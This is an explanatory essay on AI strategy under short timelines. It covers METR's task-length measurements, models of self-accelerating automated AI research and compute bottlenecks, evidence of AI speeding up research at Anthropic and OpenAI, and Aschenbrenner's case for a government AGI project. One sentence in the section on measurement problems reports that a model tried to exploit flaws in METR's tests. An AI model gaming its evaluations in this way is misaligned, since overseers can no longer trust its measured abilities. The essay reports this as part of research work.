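# AI strategy under short timelines: the debates of 2024 to 2026

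## Short timelines and AI strategy: the basic ideas

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies, researchers and donors should do about advanced AI, and how soon. It is part of macrostrategy, the study of which broad courses of action would most improve humanity's long-run prospects. A typical question is whether a given sum of money would do more good funding technical AI safety research or setting up a new regulator. The answer depends a good deal on when the most capable AI systems will arrive. People who expect them within a few years have "short timelines", and from mid-2024 that expectation spread well beyond the small group of researchers who had held it before.

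The date matters because most remedies take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements taking effect later. A doctoral student who takes up AI safety today may need five years to produce mature work. A treaty limiting AI training would need ways to check compliance, some of which engineers have yet to build, and then years of negotiation. Someone who expects the decisive systems in 2050 can reasonably fund all of this, but someone who expects them in 2028 has to consider what could be ready by then and will tend to favour people and powers already in place, such as the safety teams inside today's leading companies.

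A person who puts even odds on arrival before 2030 still gives half the probability to later dates, when the slower remedies would have time to work, so expecting an early date does not by itself settle which strategy is best. Planning depends on the probability of each date multiplied by how much anyone could change if that date were right. Two people who agree on the odds can still disagree about where effort would make a difference.

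### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Authors use different thresholds for AGI, so two forecasts of "AGI by 2030" may refer to different events. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI and to test ideas for improving it.

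Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human help. It can come before full AGI, since a system might be excellent at designing and running experiments on AI but poor at practising law. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026 the forecasters expected AI to reach that point during 2027.

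An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If this takes ten years, a legislature has time to watch developments, debate them and amend its first law, but if it takes six months, the rules in force at the start probably won't change before it ends.

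### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about timelines often mix up three questions: when AI systems will take over AI research, how fast progress will be after that, and how soon the rest of the world will feel the effects. Evidence about one may be of little use in answering the others.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who has long researched the economics of AI progress, distinguished the date from the speed. He was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and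 3 times that rate.

Davidson took this as strong evidence that automated AI research would come sooner than he had thought. He changed his view only moderately on whether an intelligence explosion would follow, because even many excellent AI researchers would need compute for their experiments, and a shortage of it could slow them later even if it has not yet. He added that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if that speedup did not cause further acceleration. So a person can expect automated research very soon, reject the intelligence explosion, and still expect change so fast that governments would struggle to keep up.

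How soon people feel the effects of AI depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across an economy. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes one in which AI hits technical limits and companies need years to fit it into complicated business processes because of customisation, security reviews and staff training. But slow adoption could also accompany fast technical progress. Hospitals and tax offices could change at their usual pace while research inside two or three companies ran far ahead. This would make policy difficult, since voters and officials would see little in daily life to warn them before the most important decisions had been made.

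### Why short timelines spread

Through the early 2020s, language models improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute and data, a pattern known as scaling. The improvement from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 was large enough that some researchers extrapolated the trend and asked what another improvement of that size would bring. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make o1 work through a problem at length before answering. This gave companies a second way to use compute to improve models. It worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and programming is a large part of AI research.

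Heads of AI laboratories began to name dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Both men had seen unreleased systems and both were raising very large sums from investors, so outsiders could reasonably read the statements as informed forecasts or as pitches to investors. Altman went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes that remark.

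AI progress in 2025 was slower than the more excited forecasts implied. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been fair reasons to expect a leap that year from the much greater use of reinforcement learning. By August, he saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, but no very large jump. He took that rate from a chart METR had published in March 2025, which had become the piece of evidence that people on all sides argued over.

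### How METR measures time horizons

Ordinary benchmarks give a percentage of correct answers, which is hard to interpret and stops being useful once models score near the top. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time.

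METR assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person about a second. In one 56-minute task, the person infers from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. The longest take many hours. To time the tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they could, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It rated each task by the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers used their own estimates.

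Each AI system then tries each task about eight times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. From its successes and failures the researchers fit a curve:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each system, *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

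The main result, published in March 2025, was that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later revision of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The researchers calculated that, if the trend held, AI would manage software tasks that take a human a month sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The trend has since steepened. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November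 and uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

| Model | Year of release | Time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
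| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

Doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. Going from a horizon of one working week to one working month takes two doublings, so at the newer 3.6-month pace the month-long horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027, at least a year earlier than the range calculated in 2025.

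### Why the measure may mislead

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of results, that a two-hour horizon is a rating of difficulty, not the length of time a system works alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

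The people METR timed were also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI systems performed as the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to a day's work by a new freelancer, which an experienced employee might finish in under two hours.

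A more serious doubt is whether results on these tasks carry over to research. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a computer could score every task in the original suite automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Much of research is different, because someone has to choose a direction or decide whether a surprising result is worth a month of work. Kwa and colleagues found that models were worse at "messier" tasks of a given length, although they were improving on these about as quickly as on the tidy ones. METR's November update includes some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, the models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs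 useful. Faisal adds that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few such tasks to fit a trend to them.

Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, makes the broadest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI, he calculates that the 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

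Part of that gap may be the difference between a newcomer and an insider, which alone accounted for a factor of 5 to 18 in METR's test. Naam also had to reconstruct the METR-style horizons from a general index of model ability. But a constant handicap of this sort would not affect the growth rate, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. This is the stronger half of the argument, though it rests so far on four months of data from one company.

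Measuring AI progress by time horizons also has problems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and some of the past growth in horizons took less improvement in AI capability than a straight line on the chart suggests.

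Long time horizons are difficult to measure because there are too few hard tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January but still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new suite covers longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates. Cheating also affects the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests.

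The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore decent evidence that AI is improving very quickly at software work with a checkable result, but it doesn't show how much of AI research is work of that kind.

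### The positions that followed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would eventually run the project to build it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario with specific dates in which automated research leads to superintelligence before the end of 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, argued instead that AI is a normal technology and that its effects will arrive over decades because it spreads slowly.

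Others accepted that an early date was possible and asked what to prepare before crunch time, the period just before and after automated AI research begins, when people will have to decide fast. Several AI safety organisations dropped or shrank research programmes they no longer expected to finish in time, and turned to policy and public persuasion. A growing number of researchers and campaigners concluded that no preparation would be enough at the current pace of AI development, and that governments or companies should agree to slow or stop it.

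## How automated AI research could speed itself up, and the evidence so far

Each of these positions depends partly on what its supporters expect to happen once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. People who expect progress to accelerate sharply at that point want plans in place beforehand, while those who expect a shortage of compute or ideas to hold it back see more room to adjust along the way.

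### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company trains a model good enough to do AI research and sets many copies of it to work. The copies find better algorithms, training data and training methods, which people in the field call "software" to distinguish them from chips. With better software, the company can run more copies on the chips it already has, or train a more capable model with the same compute. Either way, it has more research capacity to put into finding the next improvement. Since none of this needs a new data centre, Tom Davidson and others call the possible result a software intelligence explosion.

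Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. The number *r* measures the balance between these two tendencies. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Efficiency means how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of compute. Cumulative input is all the research effort to date, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people.

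In the simplest model, research input grows in proportion to efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. By the definition of *r*, doubling efficiency means multiplying cumulative input by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but a workforce twice the size supplies that effort. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

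2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At *r* = 1.2, each takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. At *r* = 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. If the first doubling took three months, the tenth would take about one month at *r* = 1.2 and more than fourteen months at *r* = 0.8. With *r* fixed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over two years. That can't happen, so anyone using the model has to add a limit to how efficient software can get.

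### Forethought's estimates

Davidson works at the research nonprofit Forethought, where he and Daniel Eth argued in early 2025 that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then tried to estimate its size. They start with AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant from then on and assume that work never pauses for safety checks or legal review.

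Their estimate of *r* starts with data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then make five adjustments to that figure.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
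| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Their adjustments are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1, the value above which progress accelerates. The first adjustment doubles *r*, and without it the same calculation gives about 0.6. They chose the factor of two as a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity.

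Their full model also has weaker feedback than the simple formula. They multiply the exponent by a second number, *p*, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and because labour is only one input to research. Under their median assumptions *p* is about 0.3, so at *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.89.

Progress can still be very fast in the model, because full automation greatly speeds up research at the start. Five AI researchers surveyed by Forethought guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and a simple economic model gave a speedup of 15 times for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times for software, with a median of 8. They estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

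The first of those probabilities depends less on *r* than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute, so an eightfold speedup in software alone yields about four years of ordinary progress in a year, even if *r* is exactly 1. The more extreme outcomes require *r* to stay high for a long time and the ceiling on software efficiency to be distant. They put that ceiling between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of software when full automation begins, but admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. They describe their whole analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

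### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

The most serious objection is that even a million brilliant automated researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips to test their ideas.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote, sets this out with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs:

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

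Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, adding labour while compute stays fixed pushes *Y* towards a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). Critics at Epoch AI borrowed a figure from American manufacturing equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times today's speed, however many AI researchers a company had. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times today's speed, and at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling.

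Davidson doubts that economists' estimates from factories apply to AI research. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research would multiply labour by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, but an intelligence explosion would bring smarter and faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one than if they were all average.

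Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that these grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the number of such near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good reply, but researchers' total compute grew rapidly throughout that decade, and in his scenario it would not.

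His own guess for ρ was between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He put the chance of a very large explosion, which would multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without new hardware, at 10–40%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily compute and researchers can replace each other at AI companies. They gathered estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. From these they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when the inputs can readily replace each other and below 1 when each needs the other. Using raw compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58, because companies had bought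 much more compute per employee as it became far cheaper relative to wages. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero, which implies that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results point to opposite conclusions. If labour can replace compute, an explosion needs only *r* above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it can't, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed staff of humans could already cause one. They find this implausible. But they lacked better data, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year, which in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If Davidson is right that the number fell, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

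### Work that people still do, and slow training runs

Automation may also stall before it is complete. If AI made nine tenths of research work instantaneous and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Davidson and Houlden's main forecast avoids this problem by starting after full automation, so it doesn't estimate how long automating the last tenth might take. They also ran a version in which AI takes over gradually, and their general conclusion about speed still held.

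Training also takes time. A new algorithm may not help with research until the company has trained a model that uses it, and a large training run can last months. The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs. A fourfold gain would cut a four-month run to one month, but the new model would then be no more capable than the old one. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their model, progress could still easily be more than three times faster over a year.

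### Trials and surveys of AI assistance

Researchers looking for evidence that the loop has begun first examined whether AI helps programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

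METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and a larger group, and published the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, so the experiment tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most.

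The first trial is the main reason to be wary of asking researchers how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Neither the trials nor the survey can give a value for *r*, because they concern how fast people work rather than how much a given amount of work improves AI.

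### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's autumn study looked at the models that the research produced. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The public evidence for this estimate is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

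Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Part of the difference may come from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that Anthropic's internal models make this reading harder to maintain. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year.

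METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge the dispute about compute.

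Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, separate from the compute it uses to train its models. In a model where progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, he finds that this growth in research compute brings AI's share below half. The argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, but it shows how much the estimate of AI's share depends on which kind of compute one counts.

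Even so, a doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps researchers a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much by working backwards from the doubling. She reasons that because software is only one source of progress, it must be improving two to three times faster. If labour and experiments matter about equally to software, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at the faster pace for months, which brings her estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The two figures are close, but METR's first trial showed how badly wrong such reports can be, and the size of Cotra's figure depends largely on the assumption that labour and experiments count equally.

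None of this evidence is enough to estimate *r*. That would require knowing how much human and AI effort went into research and how much more efficient software became as a result, after allowing for extra compute. METR saw some estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. A year at twice the old pace could also happen with *r* below 1, because a company that keeps adding chips and staff can keep going faster even if its software gains alone would fade. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the fully automated loop that *r* describes had not started.

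### Evidence from OpenAI

In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every human workday in its research organisation. That figure measures how long the systems ran, and an agent can run all day without discovering anything, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*.

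OpenAI followed this in November with a second *Research acceleration* (2026), on where its agents succeed and fail. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference (running finished models). This weakness matters for the loop because better inference code is one way to run more AI researchers on the same chips. The 46% figure also suggests that the "intern" is less independent than it sounded in September.

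In its reports, OpenAI counts agents, code and experiments, and it warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures. These counts would help estimate *r* only alongside a record of how much more efficient the resulting software was.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause. This can happen at any value of *r*, because the threshold doesn't depend on whether faster progress leads to further acceleration.

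Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

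At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. From her reading of METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it, because the pace of progress had roughly doubled and automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

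## Aschenbrenner's argument that a US government AGI project is inevitable

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, carried the feedback loop into politics: if AI is about to automate AI research, he argued, the US government will not leave the work to private companies. He had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that spring. When the 165-page essay came out in June 2024, he was also raising money for an investment fund based on its forecasts. The argument runs as follows:

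1. From 2023 to the end of 2027, extra compute and better algorithms each improve AI training by about half an order of magnitude a year. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2.) "Unhobbling", which means removing avoidable limits on what a trained model can do, adds further gains.
2. Improvement on that scale makes AGI plausible by about 2027. By AGI he means AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.
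3. Millions of automated researchers then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which leads to superintelligence by about 2030.
4. Superintelligence is a decisive military asset, and a lead of a few months could settle a conflict.
5. Private laboratories can't keep their models and methods from hostile states.
6. The US government therefore takes charge of AGI development, in some form, by 2027 or 2028.

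### The order-of-magnitude sum

Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in "effective compute", which combines raw training compute with algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the compute counts as a gain of one order of magnitude. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, raw compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He estimates that better algorithms added another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He compares this jump to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and argues that a second jump of the same size would bring models to the level of the best experts.

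For the four years after GPT-4, the trend alone gives

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 orders of magnitude,

or 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. That falls slightly short of the jump he wants to repeat. His own best guess is five, or 100,000 times, within a range of three to six. He expected about two orders from algorithms. For raw compute he thought two very likely and three plausible, if some company built a cluster costing $100 billion or more. The famous figure of 100,000 therefore needs the more ambitious assumption about compute.

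So far that assumption looks reasonable. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.8 orders of magnitude over four years. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have room for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate a single run would take about three hours, and a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut it to two minutes. Aschenbrenner had predicted about one minute. But a company may well use such a site for experiments and for serving customers instead of one very large training run.

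Unhobbling is left out of the sum because there is no good common scale for it. One example of unhobbling is letting a model reason step by step before it answers. Aschenbrenner thought the biggest remaining gain would come from letting models think for longer. Models in mid-2024 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, and he asked what they might do with millions. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal blog, counts longer thinking among his best predictions.

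### Kannegieter's objections to the timeline

Counting orders of magnitude does not show how many of them AGI requires, so the argument depends on the comparison with schoolchildren. Kannegieter (2024) attacked that comparison in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in Lawfare two months after the essay appeared. He argued that a competent high-school student can learn to drive and won't invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 solved fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems once the numbers reached five digits. On a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%, the best model scored 43%. He concluded that models match patterns and do not reason. He added that high-quality public training data might run out around 2028, and that much expert knowledge has never been written down.

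Later results count against the claim about reasoning. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records a rise on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 60% when the essay came out to 94.3% in 2026. The shortage of data has not stopped progress either, partly because of reinforcement learning.

Kannegieter's point about reliability has held up better. He argued that a research system that even occasionally fabricates results and then builds on them will soon be useless. If each step of a project is 90% reliable and nobody catches the errors, ten steps in a row succeed only 35% of the time. METR's finding that 80% time horizons are several times shorter than 50% horizons is consistent with this worry. As of late 2026, AI could not yet do all of a researcher's job, though forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a similar milestone during 2027. Forecasts of 2027 looked extreme in 2024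 but are now fairly ordinary among AI forecasters.

His other argument doesn't depend on what models can do. Leaders who think a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers. Ten more years would give them time for safety research and for building trust between states. Acting on a date that turns out to be too early would therefore do harm, and Aschenbrenner says little about this, although he admits that his error bars are large.

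### From automated researchers to a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner expects about 100 million automated researchers. He estimates that tens of millions of chips, each renting for about a dollar an hour, could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour at 2024 prices. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that output equals nearly 200 million people thinking, and he sets aside half the chips for experiments. He expects about a million times more research effort to produce only a tenfold speedup, because compute for experiments would still be scarce.

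Even a tenfold speedup may be too high an estimate, since the manufacturing figure that Davidson's critics borrowed would cap it at about sixfold. But six years of algorithmic progress in one year would still alarm any defence ministry, so the argument could survive even if this step were much weaker.

The military claim is more fragile because it depends on a fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence producing impenetrable missile defences, or drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a decisive military advantage would require AI capability to leap ahead very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep pace or intervene, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the first country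 to develop it might not gain such an advantage.

There is more agreement that security at the laboratories is weak. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to secure a national project, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by China. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. This does not show that the government has to run the research, since it could help to guard several companies instead. Government control would not guarantee secrecy either. Katzke and Futerman point out that Soviet spies obtained key information from the original Manhattan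 Project.

### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner calls the government effort "The Project". He doubts it will involve literal nationalisation, with AI researchers on the military payroll, but does not rule it out. He thinks it more likely that the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories will form a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allied democracies would join under an arrangement modelled on the secret wartime agreement in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

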